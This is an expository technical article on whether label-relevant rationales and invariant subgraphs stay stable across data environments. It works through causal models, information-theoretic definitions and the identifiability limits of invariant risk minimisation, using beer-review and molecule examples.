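# Does the label-relevant part of an input stay invariant across environments? Testing rationales, invariant subgraphs and what they leave out

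## What is being claimed when a rationale is called invariant

An invariant rationale is a part of an input whose relation to the label stays the same wherever the data come from. In supervised machine learning, a program called a model learns from examples to predict a label, such as a rating or a diagnosis, from an input, such as a text, a molecule or a row of a table. Models usually do well on new data that resemble their training data and often do worse on data from another hospital, product or laboratory. Researchers call such a change distribution shift. Many methods for handling it assume that the input consists of a rationale, which determines the label in the same way everywhere, and a remainder, whose link to the label varies across places or does not exist. If the assumption is right, a model that uses only the rationale should keep working in new places.

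### A beer review and a molecule

On the website BeerAdvocate, people review beers in free text and score aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a review with a positive smell score. One sentence describes the smell as earthy, with grass and some lemon peel. Another says the palate is similar to the aroma, and a closing remark sums up the beer. All three passages help a model predict the smell score, because beers that smell good tend to taste good and an overall verdict takes in the smell. But only the sentence about smell explains the score. That sentence is the rationale, and the rest of the review is the remainder. The palate sentence carries a spurious signal, a statistical link that can weaken or reverse elsewhere, for instance with beers that smell wonderful but taste thin.

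An environment is a source or condition of data collection with its own data distribution. Chang and colleagues suggest using the brand of beer, since some brands do better on appearance and others on palate. In their experiments, they instead sorted reviews by how well a linear regression could predict the score for one aspect from the scores for the others. They used the most predictable quarter as one environment and the next quarter as a second. So the researcher often chooses what counts as an environment. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that many datasets have no environment labels, and that even where records of hospital or device are plentiful, it is unclear which of them to use.

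Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all environments and picks the model with the lowest average error, so it exploits any signal that helps on the pool. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the danger with pictures of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's, a model trained on the pool can do well by labelling anything on a green background a cow, and then fail on a cow on a beach. The difference between 80% and 90% would have shown that the background is an unstable signal, but pooling discards that information.

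A model that predicts from only part of its input can be built from two modules. An extractor selects some of the words, and a predictor predicts the label from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair jointly on beer reviews, rewarding accurate predictions from a few adjacent words.

The second example is a molecule, which a computer can store as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Chemists attribute many properties to functional groups, small clusters of atoms with a characteristic behaviour. *Beyond Learning on Molecules by Weakly Supervising on Molecules* (2026) gives the example of the hydroxyl group, an oxygen and a hydrogen atom, which makes alcohols polar and able to form hydrogen bonds. If the label is whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test (an assay), the rationale, usually called an invariant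 subgraph when the input is a graph, might be one such group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this as the motivating case in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, where they say that a functional group can usually describe certain properties of a molecule across species and assays.

How far that holds depends on the property. *MolSC* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of adding a morpholine ring to four different scaffolds (the rest of the molecule). Polar surface area rose by 12.47 every time. QED, a score for how drug-like a molecule is, rose by 0.04 and 0.06 on two scaffolds and fell by 0.04 and 0.08 on the other two, so morpholine alone cannot be the rationale for QED. The relation between morpholine and QED would differ between two collections of molecules with different mixes of scaffolds, and in both,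 the scaffold would give information about the score that morpholine does not.

### Two claims, not one

The morpholine case contradicts two claims that papers often treat as one. In what follows, Y is the label, C is the rationale, S is the remainder and E is the environment.

Invariance is the claim that P(Y | C), the distribution of the label Y given the rationale C, is the same in every environment under consideration. Exhaustiveness is the claim that, within an environment, the remainder S adds nothing about the label once the rationale is known, so P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C).

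Information theory puts both on one scale. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about Y in bits, one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a label that never varies. The conditional mutual information I(Y; S | C) is the number of bits by which learning S reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows C. Invariance then means I(Y; E | C) = 0, and exhaustiveness means I(Y; S | C, E) = 0. By the chain rule of information theory the two add up:

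$$I(Y; S, E \mid C) = I(Y; E \mid C) + I(Y; S \mid C, E)$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the left side is zero only if both claims hold. Chen and colleagues call the invariant part fully informative when the remainder and environment together are independent of the label, given the rationale, which is the same condition. This assumption is reasonable, but it combines the two claims, and a dataset that violates it may violate only one of them.

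Other papers emphasize one claim over the other. Chang and colleagues require that the label be independent of the environment given the rationale, which is invariance. In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) require that the label be independent of the remainder given the rationale, which is exhaustiveness. They argue that this makes the rationale's link to the label invariant across remainders. Both groups call the task invariant rationalization, so a reader could mistake a result about one claim for support for the other.

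Either claim can hold without the other:

| | The remainder adds nothing | The remainder adds something |
|---|---|---|
| **Same relation to the label in all environments** | Synthetic graphs of Wu and colleagues: a small motif (a house, a cycle or a crane) fixes the label, and the larger base attached to it only tends to accompany certain motifs | The smell sentence, as Chang and colleagues model it: the overall verdict partly follows from the smell score, so it still tells something about the score |
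| **Relation differs between environments** | A functional group in two laboratories with different cut-offs for "active": the scaffold is irrelevant in both, but the group makes "active" likelier in one | The palate sentence, wrongly chosen to explain smell: its link to the score varies by brand, and the smell sentence left in the remainder adds plenty |

The laboratory example also shows why exhaustiveness must be defined "within an environment". Suppose each laboratory works with its own family of scaffolds. The scaffold then predicts the label in the pooled data, but only because it identifies the laboratory.

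*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) names the cases in the upper row of the table. It calls invariant features fully informative (FIIF) when the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment, and partially informative (PIIF) when the rest adds some in at least one. The paper illustrates this with handwritten digits to which researchers added colour. In one version, the label depends only on the digit, so colour adds nothing. In the other, the researchers corrupted the labels with noise, and colour carries information about the corrupted label that the digit lacks. Noise alone would not make colour informative in this way; colour must also depend on how the noise changed the labels. Ahuja and colleagues hold that most datasets labelled by people are fully informative, with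 exceptions such as a blurred object that annotators identify by its background. This is a judgement about how people label things, not a measurement, and it may not apply to beer scores, where the reviewer who gives the score also writes the whole text.

Each claim is also easy to satisfy on its own. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, in their example, a predictor that uses no features is invariant but nearly useless. The whole input is always exhaustive, since nothing remains outside it. An invariant rationale is useful only if it also predicts the label well.

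### Which kind of shift

The two claims relate to a standard division of distribution shifts into covariate shift and concept shift. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for models on graphs, factors the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y into P(Y | X) and P(X). Under covariate shift, P(X) changes, so different inputs appear, but P(Y | X) stays the same. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input gets a different label or different label probabilities.

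If a rationale C is both invariant and exhaustive, P(Y | X) equals P(Y | C) in every environment, and the full input can undergo only covariate shift. Concept shift in the full input therefore means that at least one of the two claims is false. The rationale may still be invariant, but then the remainder must carry label information in at least one environment. The type of shift also matters in practice. In *GOOD*'s experiments on a set of molecules split by size, the method of Wu and colleagues did well compared with competing methods under concept shift but failed under the corresponding covariate shift.

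### Three things the word "rationale" can mean

So far "rationale" has meant the part of the data that really determines the label. Two other meanings are common, and a single paper can switch between them. Wu and colleagues introduce the rationale as the subset of features that guides a model's prediction, and a page later define an "oracle rationale" that explains why the graph has its label. But they then use separate symbols for the true part and the part their extractor finds.

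Predictions can stay good even when the extracted part of an input is far from the true part. Chang and colleagues compared their own extractor with an earlier one, each picking 20 words to explain the appearance score. The earlier extractor had slightly higher accuracy on the validation reviews (82.6%, against 81.3% for theirs), but only 15.6% of its words matched passages that human annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 58.0% for theirs.

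The training data matter as much as the method. Lei and colleagues trained their extractor on subsets of reviews chosen to have weakly correlated aspect scores, so a sentence about palate was of little use for predicting the appearance score. They reported that 96% of the words it chose for appearance lay in sentences about appearance. When Chang and colleagues re-implemented the approach and trained it on reviews with highly correlated scores, the figure was about 14% for rationales of similar length. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including training set size, so correlation may not account for the whole drop.

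The remaining meaning is the part of the input that a trained model uses. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, will produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions with no guarantee that those reasons played any part in them. The paper warns of a judge who relies on such an explanation when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Researchers can't look up what a model used. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the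 task and the model.

Evidence about one of these three things is not evidence about the others. Agreement with human annotators supports the claim that an extractor found the true part, to the extent that the annotators are right. It does not establish that the predictor relied on the meaning of those words. An explanation can also be faithful to a model without identifying the true part. If a model labels an image "cow" because it contains green, a faithful explanation would highlight the grass.

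### How the idea developed

Lei and colleagues required their selective rationales to contain few words and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. They made no claim about environments. Both requirements concern the model's output on one body of data.

The idea of comparing environments came from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) builds on the fact that the distribution of a target variable, given all its direct causes, does not change when someone intervenes on other variables but not on the target. Its method tests every set of variables, keeps those whose relation to the target looks the same in all environments, and selects only the variables common to all the sets it keeps. The last step is necessary because several sets can pass. If the environments are identical, for example, comparing them cannot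 distinguish a cause from a mere correlate.

That procedure needs meaningful variables to choose from, and pixels and words are not such variables. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a representation of the input on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. They also loosened the requirement. In their numerical example, the average label for a given value of the causal variable is the same in both environments, but the scatter around that average is twice as large in one. Peters and colleagues' requirement of equal scatter would reject the causal variable, while IRM with squared error accepts it. This difference disappears for classification with the usual cross-entropy loss and an unrestricted predictor, where IRM's condition becomes exactly the invariance defined above, as Lopez-Paz (2026) restates it in *Against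 All Likelihood*. Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, adds that the evidence that it outperforms ERM was limited.

In 2020, Chang and colleagues combined the two lines of work by training an extractor to select words that predict the label equally well whether or not the predictor is also given the environment. Wu and colleagues applied the idea to graphs two years later. They had no environments to start with, so they created them by attaching the rest of one graph to the candidate rationale of another.

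### The order of the checks

Judging such a claim on a given dataset takes several checks, each of which builds on the earlier ones. The first step is to state a model of how label, rationale, remainder and environment depend on one another, which determines whether the claim concerns invariance, exhaustiveness or both. The second is to check whether the available environments differ in a way that could expose an unstable part. If they do, one can extract a candidate rationale and test whether it predicts the label equally well in environments not used to choose it. The next checks are whether the remainder contains label information that the rationale lacks, and whether the trained predictor relies on the selected part or on something that came along with it. Only then can one decide whether to discard the remainder or keep some of it.

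## Stating how the label depends on the rationale and the remainder

Whether a rationale is invariant, exhaustive, both or neither depends on how the data were generated, and researchers often cannot tell that from the data alone. They therefore start by assuming a structural causal model, which lists the variables and gives each one an equation for how its causes produce it. They usually draw the model as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An arrow from the environment E to a variable means that the variable's equation or distribution can differ between environments. Leaving out the arrow from E to the label Y means assuming that the label arises from its causes in the same way in every environment.

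### Where the remainder comes from

Ahuja and colleagues introduced the terms FIIF, where the remainder adds nothing about the label once the invariant part is known, and PIIF, where it adds something. They defined both without a causal diagram. Chen and colleagues described each case as a process that could generate a graph. Hidden quantities C and S produce the invariant subgraph and the rest of the graph, respectively, and C alone determines the label. The two cases differ in what S depends on.

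In the FIIF process, C and the environment produce S. Suppose chemists tend to attach a certain functional group to certain scaffolds, with habits that differ between laboratories. The scaffold then correlates with activity, but only because it indicates whether the group is present. Both claims hold because the scaffold adds no information about activity once the group is known, and the group's relation to activity is the same in all laboratories.

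Ahuja and colleagues give a small example of this. One binary feature equals the label, and another copies that feature with a probability that varies between environments. If the copy matches the feature 90% of the time and the two labels are equally common, the copy alone provides 0.531 bits of information about the label, out of a possible one bit, but it adds nothing once the original feature is known. So a remainder that predicts the label well on its own is not evidence against exhaustiveness.

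In the PIIF process, the label and the environment produce S. The closing verdict of a beer review is an example of S if the reviewer settles on a score for smell and then lets it influence the verdict. Invariance holds because the environment does not affect the step from C to the label. Exhaustiveness fails because the verdict reflects the score the reviewer actually gave, including whatever in it the smell sentence did not determine. C must leave part of the score undetermined for this to happen, since S could add no information about a label that C fixed exactly. Chen and colleagues omit the noise terms from their equations for simplicity, but those terms are why C is only partially informative about the label in the PIIF case.

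In real data, part of the remainder can come from the rationale and part from the label. Chen and colleagues mention such mixtures but analyse the pure cases. Whether the data is FIIF or PIIF affects the choice of method. In their comparison, invariant risk minimisation suits only PIIF, Wu and colleagues' method suits only FIIF, and Chen and colleagues' method suits both.

### Hidden causes

Both processes assume that everything relevant to the label is in C. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that tabular data seldom satisfy this assumption. Their example is predicting which households receive food stamps, where a state's economic policies may influence both household income and food-stamp receipt without appearing in the table. If such a hidden variable U influenced only the inputs, and the inputs produced the label, P(Y | X) would stay the same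 as U changed. If U influenced only the label, and the label produced the inputs, P(X | Y) would stay the same. When U influences both the inputs and the label, either distribution can change. The joint distribution of inputs and label given U does stay the same, but nobody can check this without a record of U.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, write out why this breaks invariance. Let C be the recorded causes of the label, U the unrecorded ones, and e the environment:

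$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, U)\, P_e(U \mid C)\, dU$$

The first factor in the integral is the mechanism that produces the label, which is the same in every environment. The second is the distribution of the unrecorded causes U among inputs with the same rationale. If this distribution varies across environments, P(Y | C) can vary too. Even an unrecorded cause that affects the label but not the input can have this effect, if it is more common in one environment than in another.

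In Zuo and Wang's running example, the label is the sum of a recorded cause, an unrecorded cause and noise. Another variable equals the unrecorded cause minus the recorded one, plus noise, and does not influence the label. The causes and noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. We can treat the recorded cause as the rationale and the other variable as the remainder. Raising the mean of the unrecorded cause by two raises the average label by two at every value of the rationale, so invariance fails. Exhaustiveness also fails, because the remainder carries information about the unrecorded cause. In the original environment, using the remainder along with the rationale lowers the mean squared error of the best prediction from 2 to 1.5.

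A hidden cause can even reverse a relation. Reddy and colleagues simulated data in which the label rose with the input within each environment, but the mean of a hidden common cause differed between environments. A linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. They report similar results for invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for distribution shift.

The table gives the consequences of each diagram, assuming that the environment does not act on the label's own equation.

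| Diagram | Invariance | Exhaustiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FIIF: the rationale influences the label and the remainder | Holds | Holds |
| PIIF: the rationale influences the label, and the label influences the remainder | Holds | Fails, unless the rationale fixes the label exactly |
| A hidden variable influences the label and the rationale; the remainder comes from the rationale | Fails if the hidden variable's distribution, given the rationale, changes | Holds |
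| A hidden variable influences the label and the remainder | Fails if the hidden variable's distribution, given the rationale, changes | Fails |

### The PIIF case in numbers

Chang and colleagues give an example with binary variables. The smell sentence X1, which is positive or negative, causes the smell score Y, which matches X1 with probability 0.9. Y causes the overall verdict X2, which matches Y with probability 0.9. The palate sentence X3 agrees with X1 and X2 when those two agree, and is positive or negative with equal probability when they differ. In the first environment, X1 is positive half the time. X1, X2 and X3 then each predict Y correctly 90% of the time, so selecting the single most predictive passage does not favor the smell sentence.

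In the second environment, X1 is positive 60% of the time and every other link is unchanged. The score is now positive in 58% of reviews. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a positive score given a positive verdict becomes 0.58 × 0.9 / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1), or about 0.926.

| Probability that the score matches | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a positive smell sentence (X1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
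| a negative smell sentence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a positive verdict (X2) | 0.9 | 0.926 |
| a negative verdict | 0.9 | 0.867 |
| a positive palate sentence (X3) | 0.9 | 0.912 |
| a negative palate sentence | 0.9 | 0.883 |

Only the smell sentence keeps the same relation to the score, so it is the only one of the three that is invariant on its own.

The rationale is not exhaustive. With only the smell sentence (X1) known, the uncertainty left about the score is H(Y | X1) = 0.469 bits. In 82% of reviews the discarded verdict (X2) agrees with the smell sentence, and the score then matches both with probability 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits. In the other 18% the two disagree and the score is equally likely to be positive or negative, which leaves one bit. The average is H(Y | X1, X2) = 0.258 bits, so the verdict would have removed 0.211 bits, or 45% of the uncertainty left by the rationale. The figure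 is the same in the second environment.

A predictor that uses only the smell sentence is right 90% of the time, and adding the verdict doesn't change that, because the verdict can at most turn a confident guess into a toss-up. The verdict changes only the confidence of the prediction, so a researcher who tested exhaustiveness by comparing accuracies would wrongly conclude that it adds nothing.

P(Y | X1, X2) depends only on the link from smell sentence to score and the link from score to verdict, and neither differs between the two environments. So the smell sentence and the verdict *together* are also invariant here, and they predict the score better than the smell sentence alone. Chang and colleagues look for the most predictive invariant selection, so with only these two environments and room for both passages, their criterion would select both. Revealing that including the verdict breaks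 invariance would require an environment where the verdict relates differently to the score. For instance, if verdicts matched scores only 60% of the time, the score would match the smell sentence in 86% of the cases where the two passages disagree, instead of 50%.

### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Chang and colleagues also prove that, of all the subsets of the three variables, X1 alone gives the smallest cross-entropy loss in the worst test environment an adversary can create. Cross-entropy is higher when the predictor gives less probability to the actual label. The theorem assumes that the diagram is correct, so that P(Y | X1) is the same in the test environment. It also assumes ample training data, a predictor that does not see the environment and is flexible enough to represent any distribution, and training that reaches the best possible solution. The adversary then designs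 the test environment by choosing any distribution for X1, any dependence of X2 on X1 and Y, and any dependence of X3 on X1 and X2.

The proof uses the fact that the adversary can always turn X2 and X3 into pure noise. Only X1 then carries information about the label, so no predictor can do better than one that uses X1 correctly. The adversary also can't hurt a predictor that ignores X2 and X3 by changing them.

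In the binary example, using only the smell sentence gives considerable protection against changes in how the verdict relates to the score. A predictor trained on both the smell sentence and the verdict in the first environment has a loss of 0.258 bits there. Its loss rises to 0.826 bits if the verdict becomes a coin toss, and to 1.536 bits if the verdict always contradicts the score, which is worse than ignoring the review and giving each score even odds. The predictor that uses only the smell sentence has a loss of 0.469 bits in all three cases.

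But the theorem compares only the worst environments and assigns them no probability. It doesn't establish whether beer reviewers anywhere write verdicts that contradict their scores. In this example, the predictor that uses both passages has the lower loss as long as the verdict matches the score more than about 75% of the time. Drawing on earlier work, Zuo and Wang make the general point that causal predictors are optimal in the worst case if the set of possible shifts is rich enough, but other predictors can be more accurate when the shifts are of limited strength. The theorem is a good argument for someone who expects an adversary or has no idea what will change, but a weak one for a hospital that expects its next year to look much like its last.

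### Which way the arrow points

Chang and colleagues draw an arrow from the smell sentence to the score. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021) instead draw the arrow for product reviews from the score to the text, reasoning that people write the text to explain the score.

Suppose instead that, in the binary example, the score comes first, is positive half the time, and produces the smell sentence and the verdict separately, each matching it with probability 0.9. The three variables then have the same joint distribution as in Chang and colleagues' first environment, so no amount of data from that environment could distinguish the two causal accounts. If positive scores rise to 60%, the probability of a positive score given a positive smell sentence rises from 0.9 to 0.931, and that of a negative score given a negative smell sentence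 falls from 0.9 to 0.857. The figures for the verdict are identical, so the smell sentence is no longer the more stable predictor. The distribution of the text given the score stays the same. In a third account, at least as believable for beer, the reviewer's experience of smelling the beer produces both the sentence and the score. That experience is then a hidden common cause, and invariance is no longer assured.

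Reddy and colleagues judge that the inputs cause the label in 11 of 16 tabular datasets from recent benchmarks. In the other five, far more inputs cause the label than result from it.

Veitch and colleagues study a different kind of invariance, which belongs to a predictor and not to a part of the input. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film when the task is to predict its star rating from a review. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if its prediction for each input would have been the same had Z been different and all else equal. Replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant in the review should then leave the predicted rating alone. Since nobody observes what the same reviewer would have written about a film of another genre, Veitch and colleagues work out what such a predictor must look like in ordinary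 data:

- If the label causes the text, the predictions must be independent of Z among inputs with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.
- If the text causes the label, and the link comes from how the data were selected (say, only films with at least 100 reviews), the requirement is again independence among inputs with the same label. This holds only if the part of the text that Z does not influence, together with Z, already contains all the text's information about the label.

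Independence overall and independence within each label are generally incompatible, so someone who gets the causal direction backwards will train for the wrong property. Veitch and colleagues compared penalties for the two properties on Amazon clothing reviews. In one test, they marked common words such as "the" with a meaningless suffix that correlated with the score, and then switched the marks. With the penalty that fits text written to explain a score, the share of predictions that flipped fell to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best with the other penalty. In another test, the label was whether the product was in the category "Clothing", which influences what people write, and they swapped positive and negative adjectives. The wrong penalty made the models *more* sensitive to the swap. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a predictor can satisfy it and still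 respond to Z.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the training data is also the best one in a new domain. The new domain must have the same causal diagram and the same proportions of labels. The second requirement rules out the shift from 50% to 60% positive scores that made the smell sentence fail above. When the text causes the label and a hidden cause affects both, the effects of the text and the hidden cause on the label must also add together. If the hidden cause instead changes how the text affects the label, the relation between text and label can be different in every domain, making it impossible to learn from one domain how to predict in another.

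This kind of invariance can also exclude useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is counterfactually invariant to enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail, even if detail makes reviews more helpful in every environment.

### Reasons to expect invariance, and reasons not to

The main argument for invariance, which Chen and colleagues rely on, is the assumption of independent causal mechanisms, meaning that the processes that make up the world are largely separate. Under this assumption, the process that turns C into the label neither affects the other processes nor is affected by them, so a change elsewhere, such as in the choice of scaffolds, leaves P(Y | C) unchanged. The argument is strongest where a physical process produces the label, as with molecular binding, which does not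 depend on the database a molecule appears in.

The idea remains standard in work on graphs. In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) assume that the label comes exclusively from the causal subgraph, through a mechanism that is the same in all environments. They add that any larger subgraph will generally lose this invariance. That does not follow, because if the remainder adds nothing, then P(Y | C, S) equals P(Y | C), and every larger subgraph is as invariant as the rationale. In the FIIF case, invariance cannot distinguish the rationale from larger subgraphs, so a method also needs some preference for small selections.

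The argument from separate mechanisms needs two premises: that nothing intervenes on the step that produces the label, and that the rationale contains every cause of the label whose distribution changes. Unrecorded causes and measurement error both violate the second premise. Suppose that in the binary example the data contain only a noisy record of X1 that is wrong 10% of the time, perhaps because the extractor sometimes misses a "not". In the first environment, the score matches the record with probability 0.82. In the second, it matches a positive record with probability 0.845 and a negative one with probability 0.786. The score's relationship to the record therefore changes between environments, even though its relationship to X1 stays the same. Measured rationales are nearly always records of the cause rather than the cause itself, so we should expect small departures from invariance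 even when the theory is right.

Differences in how people define the label violate the first premise. Reddy and colleagues note that each state has its own eligibility rules for food stamps, so identical households in different states can have different labels. Laboratories can set different cut-offs for activity, and annotators can disagree about what counts as positive. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization on Real-world Data*, looked through the original texts of a Twitter sentiment dataset and found many sarcastic and ambiguous messages with wrong labels. If one group of annotators catches sarcasm and another does not, the same words will get different labels. In all these cases there is an arrow from the environment to the label, and no choice of rationale removes it.

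Reddy and colleagues estimated I(Y; E | X), the information that the environment adds about the label once all the inputs are known, for eight tabular datasets. They found it well above zero in every dataset and took this as a sign of hidden common causes. The estimates are hard to accept as they stand, because seven of them lie between 1.88 and 2.13, while a yes-or-no label such as food-stamp receipt contains at most one bit of information. The significance test compares random subsets of the same data, so it would not detect an estimator that consistently overestimates. Different eligibility rules would also produce the same kind of shift without any hidden common cause.

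### The barbiturate example

Xu and colleagues use barbiturates to challenge the standard assumptions. These drugs share a core, called a pharmacophore, that binds to the target receptor and is the natural choice of rationale for whether the drug works. But the side groups attached to the core affect whether the drug reaches the receptor at all, so a method that treats them as superfluous discards something the label depends on. Xu and colleagues also point out that, even among drugs that reach the receptor, the outcome varies with the assay, the molecule's three-dimensional shape and the products of its metabolism.

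A defender of invariant subgraphs can answer the example's objection about side groups by including them in the rationale if they help determine the label. But the more the effect of each part depends on the others, as with the morpholine ring whose effect on drug-likeness changed sign between scaffolds, the closer the rationale comes to being the whole molecule. The objection about assays is stronger because the assay is not part of the molecule, so enlarging the subgraph cannot include it.

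Xu and colleagues then state two theorems. One is that an extractor can be optimal on the training data, meaning that its rationale shares as much information with the label as possible, and still leave some information about the label in the remainder on the test data. The other is that P(Y | rationale) can be the same in some environments and different in another.

Neither proof is convincing. Both assume that real environments do not vary in the orderly way that earlier methods require, and as evidence Xu and colleagues cite the drug example and unspecified failures. They conclude from this that the rationale is less informative in the test data, and therefore that the remainder must be informative. But the rationale could be less informative simply because the test labels are noisier. They then derive the theorem about P(Y | rationale) from the theorem about the remainder, but in the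 PIIF case the remainder is informative and P(Y | rationale) never changes.

The statements are still true, because each is only an existence claim, which one example is enough to prove. The overall verdict in the beer review is an example of an informative remainder. With three laboratories, only two of which use the same cut-off for activity, P(Y | rationale) agrees in two environments and differs in the third. The theorem about the remainder is also weaker than it may seem, since it concerns the information the remainder carries about the label *on its own*. The copied feature of Ahuja and colleagues carried 0.531 bits on its own and nothing beyond the rationale, so the theorem is compatible with both FIIF and exhaustiveness.

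Both theorems show only that exceptions exist. That is enough to refute the claim that every graph dataset has a rationale with a fixed relation to the label, but not to establish how often the assumption fails or by how many bits. Those quantities have to be measured, which Xu and colleagues also attempted with trained models.

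## Checking whether the environments can reveal the invariant part

An invariant rationale can exist even when it cannot be determined from the data. If two different rationales would produce exactly the same observations, an algorithm will give the same answer whichever one is correct, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. A better model or more data from the same environments will not help. Statisticians call such a rationale not identifiable. Whether a rationale is identifiable depends largely on how many environments there are, how they differ, and whether the researcher knows which environment each example came from.

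### When the environments are known

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a very simple case with a binary label and two binary features. One feature disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment. The other disagrees with probability β, which can vary, so the pair (α, β) describes an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits are an example. The digit's shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, while its colour disagrees 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other.

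If colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in both environments, its relation to the label would be as constant as shape's, and it would pass every invariance test. It would also look like the better choice, because it would predict the label more accurately than shape. Likewise, the verdict in the beer example passed the invariance criterion because its relation to the score did not differ between the two environments.

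Kamath and colleagues prove that two environments with different values of β are enough in this simple case, because only two predictors then satisfy IRM's full condition, one that uses shape alone and one that ignores the input. They extend the result to any inputs and labels with finitely many values, provided that the environments depend on some parameter through an analytic function, meaning one whose values on a small range determine it everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough to identify all the invariances of the whole family. Continuity alone is not enough, because a relation could stay constant across infinitely many training environments and start to change just beyond them. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about unseen environments.

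With continuous features, two environments may be too few, because changes in spurious features can offset one another. Suppose the scaffold of a molecule has two measured features, both spurious and with the same amount of noise. In one laboratory, they average 2 and 1 among active molecules and −2 and −1 among inactive ones. In another, they average 1 and 2 among active molecules and −1 and −2 among inactive ones. Their sum averages 3 among active molecules and −3 among inactive ones in both laboratories, so it passes any invariance test even though both features are spurious. A third laboratory where the features averaged 1 and 1 among active molecules would reveal the problem, because their sum would average 2 there.

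*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves the general rule for linear models, normally distributed features and unlimited data from each environment. If there are k spurious features and more than k environments, then, barring coincidences, every useful representation that satisfies IRM's condition uses only invariant features. With k or fewer environments, there is generally a representation that includes spurious features, satisfies the condition and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it. Sometimes even a predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower error in the training environments than the invariant one. Under this model, a study with three hospitals can therefore rule out at most two independent spurious features, and real data probably contain many more.

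This is consistent with the result that two environments suffice for finite inputs. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so an accidental match between environments is unlikely. But continuous features can be weighted in infinitely many ways, and some weighting may match by construction.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. In many dimensions, nearly all examples from an environment lie within a certain distance of its average. The predictor matches the ideal invariant one within that distance of each training environment's average and matches ERM elsewhere. With 100 spurious features and a radius of about 14 standard deviations, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside these regions, according to their bound, so those examples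 barely affect IRM's penalty. In a new environment far from all the training ones, almost every example falls outside. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough there, the predictor's error rate is at least about 97.5%.

The construction shows that a low IRM penalty does not, in general, guarantee that a predictor is safe in distant environments. It does not show that training would produce such a patchwork. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting, but an existence proof cannot support a conclusion that strong.

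### What IRM does in practice

IRM's full condition is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a simpler version that checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would reduce the error. For squared error and labels of −1 and 1, a predictor f passes if, in every environment e,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[(f(X) - Y)\,f(X)] = 0$$

Kamath and colleagues found that a predictor can pass this check without being invariant. In the environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), one such predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both point to a positive label, which is too high in both environments. When shape points to positive but colour to negative, it outputs 0.29, which is too low because the average labels are 0.38 and 0.50. The two errors cancel out in the check.

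Of the predictors that pass, this one has the lowest training loss, so the simpler version of IRM selects it. When the colours reverse, in environment (0.1, 0.9), its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the exact version of IRM. Adding training environments does not help if β is below 0.28 in all of them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these settings, the failure was milder, and practical IRM did about as well as ERM. With Arjovsky and colleagues' original settings, IRM clearly outperformed ERM.

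Sampling error can also make this simpler IRM fail. Its strict form finds the invariant predictor when given the environments (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3). But when Kamath and colleagues changed each probability by at most 0.005, to mimic finite samples, the method returned a predictor that always outputs zero. A usable test therefore has to tolerate small differences, and the researcher has to choose the tolerance.

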